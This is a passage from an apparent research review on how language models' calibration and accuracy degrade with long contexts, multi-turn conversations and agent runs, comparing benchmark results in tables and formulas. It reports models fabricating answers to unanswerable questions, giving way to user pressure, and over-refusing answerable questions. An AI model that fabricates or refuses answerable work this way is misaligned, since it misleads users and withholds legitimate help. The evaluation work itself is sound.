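| GLM 4.6 | Overall accuracy | 93% | 86% | 38% |
| GLM 4.7 | Fabrication | 18% | 10% | 47% |
| GLM 4.7 | Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 57% |

Suppose an operator sets an alarm to go off when fabrication rises 5 points above its short-context value. With GLM 4.6, the alarm goes off at 128,000 tokens, before the collapse at 200,000. With GLM 4.7, it does not go off at 128,000, because fabrication has dropped by 7 points. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7's overall accuracy is 26 points lower and it fails nearly half of the trap questions, though an operator could reasonably have concluded from the result at 128,000 that it handles long documents well.

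Overall accuracy can't establish which failure came first, because it includes the trap questions. The scores at 32,000 tokens imply that trap questions make up about a third of the total. If that share was the same at 128,000 tokens, accuracy on the other questions fell by about 8 points in both models. GLM 4.7 would then have become less accurate while fabricating less, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. In GLM 4.6, accuracy and fabrication would have worsened together.

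Roig's first study doesn't include GLM 4.7, but it gives separate scores for GLM 4.6 at every length:

| GLM 4.6 | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 94% | 91% | 47% |
| Aggregation | 87% | 69% | 20% |
| Fabrication | 10% | 23% | 79% |

At 128,000 tokens, fabrication had risen by 13 points, while grounding had fallen by only 2. This fits the hypothesis that calibration degrades before accuracy, but only for easy questions, since aggregation fell by 18 points at the same length. A rise in fabrication might give early warning for an agent that only looks up single notes, but an agent that has to count closed accounts across many files would already be making more mistakes.

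At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 failed 79% of the trap questions, which have no answer, and got only 47% of the single-document questions right. At that length, whether it answered depended little on whether an answer existed.

Roig tested 11 models at all three lengths in the first study. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, they followed three patterns:

| Change by 128,000 tokens | Models | Later fall in grounding, 128,000 to 200,000 tokens |
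|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rose by 9 to 19 points, grounding changed by about 3 at most | GLM 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Coder 480B | 44 points in GLM 4.6, 6 to 9 in the others |
| Grounding fell by 8 to 14 points, fabrication did not rise | Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 Coder 30B | 4 to 21 points |
| Grounding held, fabrication rose by less than 2 points or fell | Qwen3 30B, Qwen3 Next 80B, two versions of Qwen3 235B | 5 to 10 points |

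Fabrication rose before grounding fell in four of the 11 models. But the rise was nearly useless as a warning outside GLM 4.6, because grounding later fell by 6 to 9 points in the other three, about as much as in the models whose fabrication had not risen.

Even these patterns are uncertain, because the test at 32,000 tokens had only 11 trap questions. Qwen3 Next 80B's fabrication rate was 41% on those questions, 20% in a second test with 600 trap questions on texts of similar length, and 7% in the later study, which reports each model at its best setting.

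### Why the two benchmarks disagree

VeyraBench found rising refusals and no fabrication, while RIKER found that fabrication usually rises with length. The choice of models may account for part of the difference. At 32,000 tokens, the lowest fabrication rate among RIKER's 35 models was 1%, for GLM 4.5, and the highest was 78%, for the small model Granite 4.0 H Tiny. A study of five models could easily include only models that rarely fabricate. Open weights can't fully explain the difference, since VeyraBench's two Qwen models have open weights and never fabricated either.

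However, the same model can behave differently in different tests. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in a condensed version of Balzac's novels and asked 30 questions at a time, some of them about things the text never mentions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which never fabricated in VeyraBench, got 83% of those questions right on average and 78% when its context window was full.

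The same experiment tested the effect of the prompt. The standard version told models to give the most logical answer that the text directly supports. The stricter version added that they should say so if the text doesn't mention something, and should not make anything up. This hardly affected Haiku, which went from 83% to 82% on the questions without an answer. The effect on ChatGPT-5-mini was large:

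| Context and prompt | Right on facts stated in the text | Right on questions without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all lengths, standard | 96% | 74% |
| Average over all lengths, strict | 90% | 90% |
| Full window of 272,000 tokens, standard | 89% | 73% |
| Full window of 272,000 tokens, strict | 72% | 90% |

Averaged over all lengths, the strict prompt raised scores by 16 points on questions without an answer and lowered them by 6 on questions with one. When the context window was full, the gain and the loss were both 17 points. The prompt thus improved the model's judgement on average, but in the longest context it only made the model decline more often.

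With either prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini did about as well on unanswerable questions in a full context window as it did on average, but its accuracy on stated facts was clearly below its average. Its accuracy therefore fell with length without any rise in fabrication. None of the other three models clearly fabricated more before their accuracy fell, either.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili warn that a high score on unanswerable questions can hide the fact that a model is refusing questions indiscriminately, which they call "faithfulness masking". In one test, they clustered ten facts around the middle of a full context window. ChatGPT-5-mini answered none of the questions about those facts correctly with either prompt, but scored 100% on the questions without an answer.

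Differences in scoring probably explain less. On both benchmarks, refusing is the only correct response to a question without an answer. RIKER's fabrication rate is an error rate, so it could include garbled or endless output as well as invented facts, but Roig found that most models almost never produced endless output on the trap questions. A more important difference is that RIKER counts a refusal of an answerable question as an ordinary error. If a model began refusing such questions, as Haiku did, RIKER would record a fall in grounding.

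Question design may matter as much as any of these. RIKER takes the names in its trap questions from the same pool as the real ones, so the documents are full of plausible near matches. It also often tells models to reply with only a number, which may discourage "unknown". In VeyraBench's catalogue, entries of the same type all list the same attributes, so a missing one is easier to notice. Nobody has yet run RIKER's questions with VeyraBench's models and prompts, which would help separate these explanations.

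### Adding "none" as a possible answer

Long-context benchmarks have included unanswerable questions for some time. Michelangelo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, has a task with "I don't know" as a possible answer. BEAM, a newer benchmark of long conversations, scores abstention among other abilities.

*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) includes a particularly clean experiment on over-abstention. It uses OneRuler, a benchmark in 26 languages, in which models must report a "magic number" hidden in a book, at four lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "none" if no such number exists. In the simplest task the number is always there, so "none" is always wrong. Kim and colleagues ran this task with and without that instruction.

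The extra sentence lowered accuracy, especially in long contexts. Many errors in the benchmark were false reports that the number didn't exist, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high was especially prone to them. At 128,000 tokens, its accuracy on the retrieval tasks was 67% in English but 92% in Polish, so length alone didn't determine when it failed.

The sentence changes neither the book nor the number. If a model reports the number when "none" isn't mentioned but denies that it exists when "none" is allowed, it can still find the number but has too little confidence in what it found. This is better evidence than VeyraBench's that willingness to answer can fail before retrieval does, because both versions ask for the same fact. The timing is still uncertain, because without the "none" option a model with serious doubts reports its best guess and gets full marks. Accuracy in that version may therefore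 hide a retrieval problem that has already begun.

A prompt can therefore change which failure appears first. If an operator tells the billing agent to say when it can't find a rule, the agent may wrongly report that a rule is missing at context lengths where it would otherwise have applied the right one.

### The effect of reasoning training

Most current agents use reasoning models, and training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. The researchers made some of these questions by taking ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleting the information before the final question.

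One experiment compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning versions. The s1.1 model became more accurate on the answerable mathematics and science problems but much worse at declining the unanswerable ones. It often invented the information those problems were missing.

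Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning improved its accuracy, but abstention stayed the same on one set of problems and got worse on another. A model's own reasoning is part of its context, so abstention worsened in this case while the context grew and accuracy improved. However, the extra tokens were reasoning about the problem, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a context fills up with tool output.

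The reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. An operator who can read the reasoning might therefore get a better signal than one who sees only answers, but showing the reasoning to the automatic judge also led it to find abstention where none was needed.

AbstentionBench doesn't vary the length of the supplied text, so it can't show whether reasoning models begin to fabricate at shorter context lengths than other models. Eliav ran VeyraBench's Qwen models with reasoning switched off, which AbstentionBench suggests is another reason they never fabricated. Eliav also suggests that developers may now penalize confident mistakes in training, which would teach models to decline when they are unsure. If so, the models in AbstentionBench, which date from 2025 or earlier, may fabricate more readily than current ones.

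Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on questions without long documents, a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals. In ChatGPT-5-mini, a similar instruction hurt performance modestly on average and much more when the context window was full, so a prompt that works well in short tests may make a model abstain too often late in a run.

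### Over-abstention as a possible early sign

Unlike calibration error, refusals are visible while the agent is running. Claude Haiku's refusal rate also changed so much that detecting the change would take a handful of test questions instead of hundreds. An operator could ask the agent about five false claims that its files contradict, and pause the run if it declines to judge at least two. This would pause Haiku's run 97% of the time at 64,000 tokens, assuming VeyraBench's refusal rates and independent questions.

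The same rule would work less well for other models:

| Model and context length | Chance of an alarm | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 64,000 tokens | 97% | 98–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 2,000 tokens | 17% | 98–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 tokens | 57% | 93% |

Sonnet's alarm at 2,000 tokens would be false. Gemini's would come at 256,000 tokens, though the model had still not failed at 512,000. An operator would first have to measure each model's normal refusal rate, using the same prompt and file format as in the real run.

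Refusals during ordinary work are harder to interpret than refusals of test questions. An agent may be right that a file lacks the information, or it may stop work early for other reasons. Models that tend to answer when unsure, as the GPT models did in Chroma's tests, may not refuse at all. With those models, the operator would need trap questions, where the right response is to decline, but GLM 4.7 passed more of these at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000.

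## Drift over conversation turns and long outputs

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers supplied the text that lengthened the context. In a conversation or a long answer, the model writes much of that text itself, and its earlier words influence what it writes next.

Suppose the billing agent judges from a payment record that account 70413 is closed. It is right about such records 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence, so it is well calibrated. It writes its conclusion in its notes, and an hour later it reads both the record and the note. If it treats the note as a second, independent opinion that is also right 70% of the time, the odds multiply:

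$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 5.4$$

These odds correspond to 84% confidence, and another such note would raise it to 93%. But both notes come from the same record, so the agent is still right only 70% of the time. Its calibration would have failed while its accuracy stayed the same, as the hypothesis predicts.

Adding documents doesn't have this effect, because an unrelated article may distract a model but doesn't contain the model's own earlier mistakes. However, a model's own text can also lower its accuracy, because later steps that rely on a mistaken note will be wrong too. There are therefore reasons to expect either calibration or accuracy to degrade first. Experiments are also harder to control, because each model writes a different context.

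### Asking a model to elaborate

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence changes when it builds on its own answer. The study compared three conditions:

- a single answer to each question;
- a conversation of five turns, in which four neutral prompts, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", follow the question;
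- the same question asked five times in separate sessions, with no memory of the earlier ones.

The conversation condition used only 15 questions per model: five factual, five technical and five open-ended. Harshavardhan expected confidence to rise over the conversation. It fell by 3.2 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely moved in Gemini 3.1 Pro (+0.1) and GPT-5.2 (+0.7). ECE changed much more:

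| Model and condition | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, conversation | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, separate sessions | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, separate sessions | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
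| GPT-5.2, conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.2, separate sessions | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.355 to 0.629 over the conversation. Its confidence hardly changed, so the rise must come mostly from answers that the study marked right at the first turn and wrong at the fifth, about four of the 15. This is the reverse of self-anchoring drift, which Harshavardhan defines as a change in confidence without a matching change in accuracy.

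The fourth turn makes even that reading doubtful. The models were close to 100% confident on the factual and technical questions, so an ECE of 0.059 allows only one or two wrong answers, while 0.629 requires about nine. A neutral request to elaborate would have had to make GPT-5.2 get about seven more answers wrong in one turn. The other two models' ECE also fell at the second and fourth turns and rose at the third and fifth. A pattern shared by three different models more likely comes from the prompts or the grading. For example, a reply to "Is there anything important you would add?" may not repeat the original answer, so a grader could mark it wrong.

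The separate sessions point to the same problem. A model has no memory of earlier sessions when it starts a fresh one, so its ECE should stay about the same. Gemini's fell from 0.327 to 0.005, which implies that the study marked about five answers wrong in the first session and none in the next four. If the order of the sessions made no difference, the probability that all five questions would have their one wrong answer in the first session would be 1 in 3,125. The lack of memory also rules out Harshavardhan's explanation that the model improves naturally and that conversation suppresses this improvement.

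Most of the drop came from the open-ended questions, on which Claude scored close to zero. These questions have no single correct answer, but the study marked each reply as either right or wrong, so an ECE computed from those scores provides little evidence about calibration.

The confidence figures are more credible because they don't depend on grading. Claude's confidence on the open-ended questions fell from about 87% to 78% over the conversation, while its overall confidence barely changed across separate sessions. But this rests on five questions, and with three models tested, there was about an 8% chance of at least one result this significant even if no model drifted. The paper also describes the measurement inconsistently, since it reports confidence at the first and last turns from a prompt it describes as appearing only once in each conversation. If the decline is real, Claude became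 more cautious when it reread its own answers, the opposite of the billing agent that counts its notes as evidence.

### Calibration under pressure from a user

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* grades factual answers, which makes its calibration figures easier to interpret. Its measure, ECE@T, is ordinary ECE calculated only from the answers at turn *T*. The models first answered a trivia or science question in a few words. A simulated user then challenged the answer with one of eight kinds of message, from "Are you certain about that?" to insults and suggestions of a different answer. The conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns.

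From the first turn to the second, ECE rose by 10.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 9.6 in Qwen2.5 7B and 2.9 in Gemma 2 9B, averaged over several confidence signals and three sets of questions. Accuracy fell at the same time. In Llama, far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Among the conversations in which Llama's confidence increased, an average of 23.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one. Only the first two turns can be compared fairly, because later turns contain only the conversations in which the model had not yet given in.

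The study includes a useful control, though its purpose was to compare calibration methods. The researchers recomputed the token probabilities of each turn's answers with only the original question in the context. The table gives ECE on trivia questions.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2, with the conversation | Turn 2, question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 26.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |
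| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2% | 15.5% | 10.3% |

The last two columns evaluate the same answers, so accuracy can't explain the difference between them. The conversation makes a newly adopted wrong answer look likely, but the question alone does not. When confidence was measured without the conversation, it was about as well calibrated at the second turn as at the first, even though the answers had got worse.

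An operator with access to token probabilities could use this by checking an agent's conclusion in a fresh context that contains only the relevant record. The check would fail if the conclusion depended on something else in the history. For example, the billing agent's record for customer 70413 doesn't mention that numbers beginning with 7 belong to closed accounts.

The researchers also trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state during the conversation. In Llama, it reduced ECE at the second turn to 2.3%. In one conversation, its estimate rose from 0.65 to 0.75 as the model kept answering that Henry IV was the first king of the House of Lancaster, then fell to 0.44 when the model switched to Henry of Grosmont. The network had to be trained on graded conversations of the same kind, but its success suggests that the model's internal state still contains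 information about whether an answer is good after the ordinary confidence signals have become unreliable.

### Calibration as helpful information arrives

Zhang and colleagues studied conversations in which accuracy rises. A model had to identify an object or a city from a growing list of clues, or answer quiz questions whose clues got easier. It gave its best guess at every turn. Since conversations differ in length, the researchers divided the turn number by the total number of turns and sorted answers into *B* levels of progress. Their measure is

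$$\mathrm{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

InfoECE is the average size of the overconfidence gap across the levels. Unlike standard ECE, it doesn't group answers by confidence, so overconfident and underconfident answers at the same level can cancel out.

A second measure, Kendall's τ, shows how consistently confidence rises as clues arrive. It is the number of pairs of turns in a conversation where the later turn has higher confidence, minus the number where it has lower confidence, divided by the total number of pairs. If confidence goes from 40% to 55%, 50% and then 70%, five pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. A model whose confidence rises at every turn, from 90% to 99%, would have a τ of 1 even if all its answers were wrong.

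Most signals were badly calibrated. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on the city game, where it guessed right only 18.6% of the time:

| Confidence signal | InfoECE | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 65.5% | 0.17 |
| Agreement among samples | 56.9% | 0.03 |
| Probability that the answer is true | 80.0% | 0.03 |
| Probability that the clues are sufficient | 5.3% | 0.82 |

For the last two signals, the researchers asked the model a two-choice question and measured the probability of the "yes" or "true" token. Asking whether the clues determine the answer worked much better here than asking whether the answer is right. Early in the game, many cities fit the clues, and the model would readily rate its own guess as true without accounting for the other cities. The advantage was smaller in other models and games, and with Qwen2.5 72B on the object game, the question about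 clues had an InfoECE of 45.9%, slightly worse than the question about truth.

The placebo exchanges in this study come closest to testing the hypothesis. They add a turn but no information, so any rise in confidence after one is unjustified. The table shows average confidence in the city game.

| Model and signal | Before | After a placebo | After a real clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer is true | 73.6% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
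| Llama 3.1 70B, answer is true | 88.2% | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, answer is true | 39.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, answer is true | 52.0% | 66.6% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, clues are sufficient | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |

In two of the four models, an empty exchange raised confidence in the answer by 12 to 15 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was slightly larger than the one from a real clue. A rise like this could make calibration fail before accuracy. But the effect did not appear in the other two models, and in the object game the empty exchange lowered this confidence by an average of 4 points. Stated percentages, which the billing agent reports, moved by less than 2 points on average in either game. All four models date from 2024.

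Zhang and colleagues also replaced each conversation with a short summary of its clues. In the results they list, accuracy changed by about 2 points or less, but confidence sometimes changed sharply. In the city game, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence fell from 87% to 73%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 81% to 88%. An agent's software does something similar during compaction, when it replaces older text with a summary. Confidence may therefore jump just after compaction because of the new format, even if the quality of the agent's work hasn't changed.

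### The claim that calibration erodes over long interactions

This study is also the main evidence for Hu and colleagues' claim that calibration worsens because models lose access to a long conversation while their confidence stays high. Its experiments don't establish either part of that claim.

First, the conversations were short, averaging seven or eight brief question-and-answer turns in the object and city games. Second, accuracy generally rose as clues accumulated. If confidence starts near 90% and accuracy near zero, rising accuracy narrows the gap, so calibration can improve during the conversation. Third, the models showed little sign of forgetting earlier clues. If they had been forgetting them, a summary should have noticeably improved their accuracy, but it hardly changed it.

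Models may still lose access to information in the context during harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite Laban and colleagues, who found that models did significantly worse when a task arrived over several turns than when it arrived all at once. The other research behind the erosion claim, on how models overlook material in the middle of a context, also concerns accuracy. Neither line of work establishes that confidence stays high when accuracy falls.

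The experiments in which a user challenges the model's answers fit the claim better, since expected calibration error (ECE) rose as the models grew more overconfident. But calibration worsened after a single challenge, in a very short context. A billing agent that works alone for four hours also has nobody trying to persuade it, although it may read a file that contradicts its conclusions.

### Accuracy within a long answer

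Calibration drift can also be studied within a single long answer, without any replies from a user. On SALT, the benchmark introduced in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, the ECE of average token probabilities rose from about 0.2 to above 0.5 over the course of an answer. The paper also analyzes accuracy, which helps identify the cause of the rise.

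SALT's main results cover six tasks, including multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output and listing words from a passage in order. Across more than 50 models, accuracy was higher early in the answer than late. The most detailed measurements come from a task in which a model copies out a strand of DNA and replaces each letter with its partner: A with T, C with G, and the reverse. No letter depends on any other, so researchers can change earlier parts of an answer without changing what should come next. They did this as follows:

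1. They took a model's answer and chose a target letter.
2. They replaced some correct letters before the target with wrong ones, or some wrong letters with correct ones.
3. They asked the model to write the target again, and compared the result with what it wrote after its original text.

Corrupting earlier letters lowered the chance of a correct target by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting them raised it by 12. The share of errors across the whole answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. This is direct evidence that a model's early errors cause later ones, even in a task where it could ignore its previous output.

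Position also mattered after the researchers adjusted for earlier errors:

| Earlier letters that are correct | Predicted accuracy at the start | Predicted accuracy in the longest answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92% | About 23% |
| None | 25% | About 2% |

On average, accuracy fell by 43 points with the adjustment and 50 without it, and 95% of the adjusted fall came within the first 67 letters. The paper concludes that earlier errors govern accuracy and that length has a limited effect, but accuracy fell substantially, from 92% to 23%, even with no earlier errors. The comparison between the two effects is uncertain because the researchers changed earlier letters experimentally but could only observe the effect of length.

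If confidence had stayed constant in the DNA task, the 43 to 50 point fall in accuracy would have raised the overconfidence gap by the same amount. ECE rose by only about 30 points. The comparison is rough, since the ECE curve isn't limited to the DNA task, but the fall in accuracy is easily large enough to explain the rise in ECE. SALT therefore gives no reason to think that calibration failed first.

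This also explains why the recalibrated scores' ECE started high and then dropped. Recalibration mapped each confidence level to its average accuracy across all parts of the answers. Since most parts come after the early fall in accuracy, the corrected confidence would be too low at the start and about right later.

SALT's scoring may exaggerate the decline. It compares each letter with the correct letter at the same position, so if a model skips one letter and then continues perfectly, nearly everything after the gap counts as wrong. The model's probabilities would remain high because it is still replacing each letter correctly. When the researchers allowed for such gaps, scores rose, especially on a logic task. Similarly, an agent that skips one row of a customer table could then confidently put many entries in the wrong place.

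Confidence scores also did little to help find errors within an answer. For many models, AUROC for the smallest pieces of a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7, so right and wrong pieces often had similar scores. When the researchers pooled all answers, scores for whole lines separated right from wrong better than scores for small pieces. An operator may therefore learn more from the confidence of a complete command than from that of each number in it.

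### Uncertainty in a model's own text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared how models handle their own text and human text of the same length. They measured two quantities, where *p̂* is the model's probability distribution over texts and *p*\* is the distribution of human texts:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \hat p}\,[-\log \hat p(Y)], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\,[-\log \hat p(Y)]$$

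The entropy *H* measures how uncertain the model is when it writes, and the log loss *L* measures how poorly it predicts what people wrote. The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. If its entropy is higher, it is more uncertain than its performance on human text warrants, and its writing tends to become incoherent, while lower entropy tends to make its writing repetitive.

Cao and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. As the text grew longer, the models' log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, but the entropy of their own text kept rising. The rise came from the models continuing their own output, since length alone would also have made human text harder to predict.

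These models became less certain (their entropy rose) as their output grew longer, whereas the hypothesis is usually associated with overconfidence. Earlier research had found that the quality of generated text declines as entropy rises, but Cao and colleagues did not measure which change begins first.

Larger models might be expected to avoid the problem. To explain why they may not, Cao and colleagues use a simple theoretical model that goes wrong once it writes a token it saw only once in training. If the chance of this is 0.1% per token, 63% of texts will have gone wrong after 1,000 tokens. More training data makes such tokens less likely, but it also introduces new rare ones. With *m* training tokens, the chance of writing one is proportional to

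$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

where α measures how quickly frequency drops from common tokens to rare ones. For ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. For code it is about 1.5, and ten times as much data cuts the chance by a little over half.

The measurements roughly matched this prediction. In the newer model families, the gap between entropy and log loss shrank with model size with an exponent of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code, so scale may help an agent that writes programs more than one that writes long reports. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap by a factor of ten would require ten billion times as much data.

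Most of these results come from base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning lowers entropy, and in the largest models it made entropy too low. So operators of deployed agents may never see the rising uncertainty that Cao and colleagues measured. An agent could still be accumulating errors without showing it, since instruction tuning also increased the log loss on human text.

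### Longer reasoning and overconfidence

A reasoning model writes long passages before it answers, so it could talk itself into a mistake without any conversation. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, describe how this might happen:

1. The model settles on an initial answer in its first few tokens.
2. Each later token depends on that answer, so the reasoning tends to support it.
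3. The model bases its stated confidence on how consistent the reasoning looks.

Confidence then rises with every supporting sentence, but the initial answer is no more likely to be right. Like the billing agent with its notes, the model treats its own words as independent evidence. If this account is right, longer reasoning would make calibration fail while accuracy stayed flat. However, this result depends on the assumption that the model never changes its initial answer, and the paper acknowledges that real models do.

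The experiment used 47 trick questions and four limits on reasoning, from none to about 2,048 tokens. Only Llama 3.1 8B completed all four. Of the 1,368 requests to this model and a larger one, 574 produced usable answers, so the results may overrepresent questions that the models answered in a usable format. In one case, the model gave the same wrong answer to a logic question with 100% confidence, both without reasoning and after a little.

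The calibration figures don't support the paper's claim that long reasoning causes overconfidence. ECE fell from 0.104 at about 128 tokens to 0.050 at 512 and 0.015 at 2,048. Accuracy fell from 73% to 65% between about 128 and 512 tokens, so calibration improved as accuracy got worse. The paper's statement that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every token limit can't be true if the ECE figures are right, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

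The SALT study offers broader evidence on reasoning, although it compares ordinary models with reasoning versions of the same design and size rather than varying the amount of reasoning. The reasoning versions were much more accurate and had lower ECE, which a statistical analysis attributed entirely to their higher accuracy. But their confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The size of this loss is unclear because the main text reports a 23% fall in AUROC and an appendix reports about 5%. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step had a similar but weaker effect, with a fall of about 2%.

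## Confidence during long agent runs

The operator of the billing agent needs to know both the probability that the next command is right and the probability that the whole migration succeeds. Most studies of agent runs test confidence only against the outcome of the whole run.

### From single steps to whole runs

Li and colleagues adapt definitions from Oh and colleagues to separate the two levels:

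$$u_t = U\bigl[P(a_t \mid e_{t-1}, o_{t-1})\bigr], \qquad u(\tau) = A(u_1, \dots, u_T)$$

Here *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, *e*ₜ₋₁ is the state of the environment, including the history of the run, and *o*ₜ₋₁ is the latest tool result or message. The function *U* turns the probabilities of the possible actions into one number, such as their entropy. For stated confidence, the number is 100 minus the stated percentage. The function *A* combines the values of all *T* steps into one value for the trajectory τ.

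Oh and colleagues start from the sum of the steps' uncertainties, which exactly equals the uncertainty of the whole run if *U* is entropy. In principle, the sum also includes uncertainty about what users and tools will reply, which is hard for an agent to estimate. The sum grows with every step, so a long run looks uncertain even if each step has low uncertainty. Researchers therefore often use the mean across steps, or the uncertainty of the most uncertain step or the last step.

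Suppose the billing agent takes five steps and reports 95, 95, 40, 95 and 95% confidence:

| Way of combining the steps | Confidence in the run |
|---|---|
| Mean | 84% |
| Lowest | 40% |
| Last | 95% |
| Product | 33% |

The best confidence value to use depends on whether the agent can recover from its third step. If it copied the wrong records and never noticed, the lowest value is the best guide. If it searched the wrong folder and then found the right one, the last value is better.

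Multiplying the confidences seems natural when every step has to be right, but it assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with two steps, each of which is right half the time. The agent reports 50% for each, so its step confidence is perfectly calibrated. If both steps depend on the same fact, they succeed or fail together, and the run succeeds 50% of the time. If each is right only when the other is wrong, the run never succeeds. The product is 25% in both cases. With success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between the outcomes, the general formula is

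$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In agent runs, ρ tends to be positive because one mistake makes others more likely. Lin and colleagues measured this on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps implied that 49% of runs would complete them without a wrong step, but 62% did. Good calibration on single steps therefore doesn't guarantee a calibrated forecast for the whole run.

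Averaging over a run can also work poorly. Oh and colleagues averaged three signals over customer-service runs by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 and got AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. In one set of tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply late in failing runs than in successful ones.

### Confidence at the last step

Li and colleagues ran the most thorough study of how confidence develops during long runs. They gave five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The models worked on 646 questions from three benchmarks: BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. All earlier text stayed in the context unsummarized, so the context grew throughout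 each run.

At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Score for the run | Mean AUROC at completion |
|---|---|
| Last step | 0.84 |
| Highest step | 0.82 |
| Mean of the last three steps | 0.80 |
| Mean of the last five steps | 0.78 |
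| Mean of all steps | 0.71 |
| Lowest step | 0.69 |

On average, the last confidence score alone predicted failure better than any combination with earlier scores. The lowest score in a run was the worst predictor, so a single doubtful step was a poor sign of failure. Token probabilities were generally worse predictors than stated confidence.

Li and colleagues tested how early the signals become useful by measuring AUROC at every tenth of the way through runs with at least 11 steps. Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. The AUROC of stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at the last step. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone at any point.

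Calibration also improved during the run. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed, and ECE was 0.46. At the end, mean confidence was 65% and ECE was 0.34. Each ECE equals mean confidence minus the 31% success rate, so the agents were overconfident at practically every confidence level, and calibration improved because their confidence fell.

Confidence was closest to the success rate and best at ranking the runs at the last step, when the context was longest. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. These averages also don't fit Oh and colleagues' view that a growing context inflates stated confidence.

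However, the study can't show whether calibration or accuracy degrades first, because it labels whole runs rather than individual steps. An agent also has more information at the end of a search than in the middle, which may hide any harm from the longer context.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the main experiments, the prompt asked how likely a step was to produce relevant information, not how likely the agent was to answer correctly. An agent could be right that 77% of its searches will be useful and still fail most questions, so the 46-point gap partly reflects a mismatch between what the agent estimated and what the researchers scored. The two are closer at the last step, when the agent is often confirming an answer. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts about the final answer, using one model on two benchmarks. AUROC again stayed low until late in the run, but they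 did not test calibration with these prompts.

### Path switching

Agents often give up on one line of search and try another, which Li and colleagues call path switching. Their example is a question about a person who ran a school between the 1940s and the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
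| 2 | Search again with different wording | 65% |
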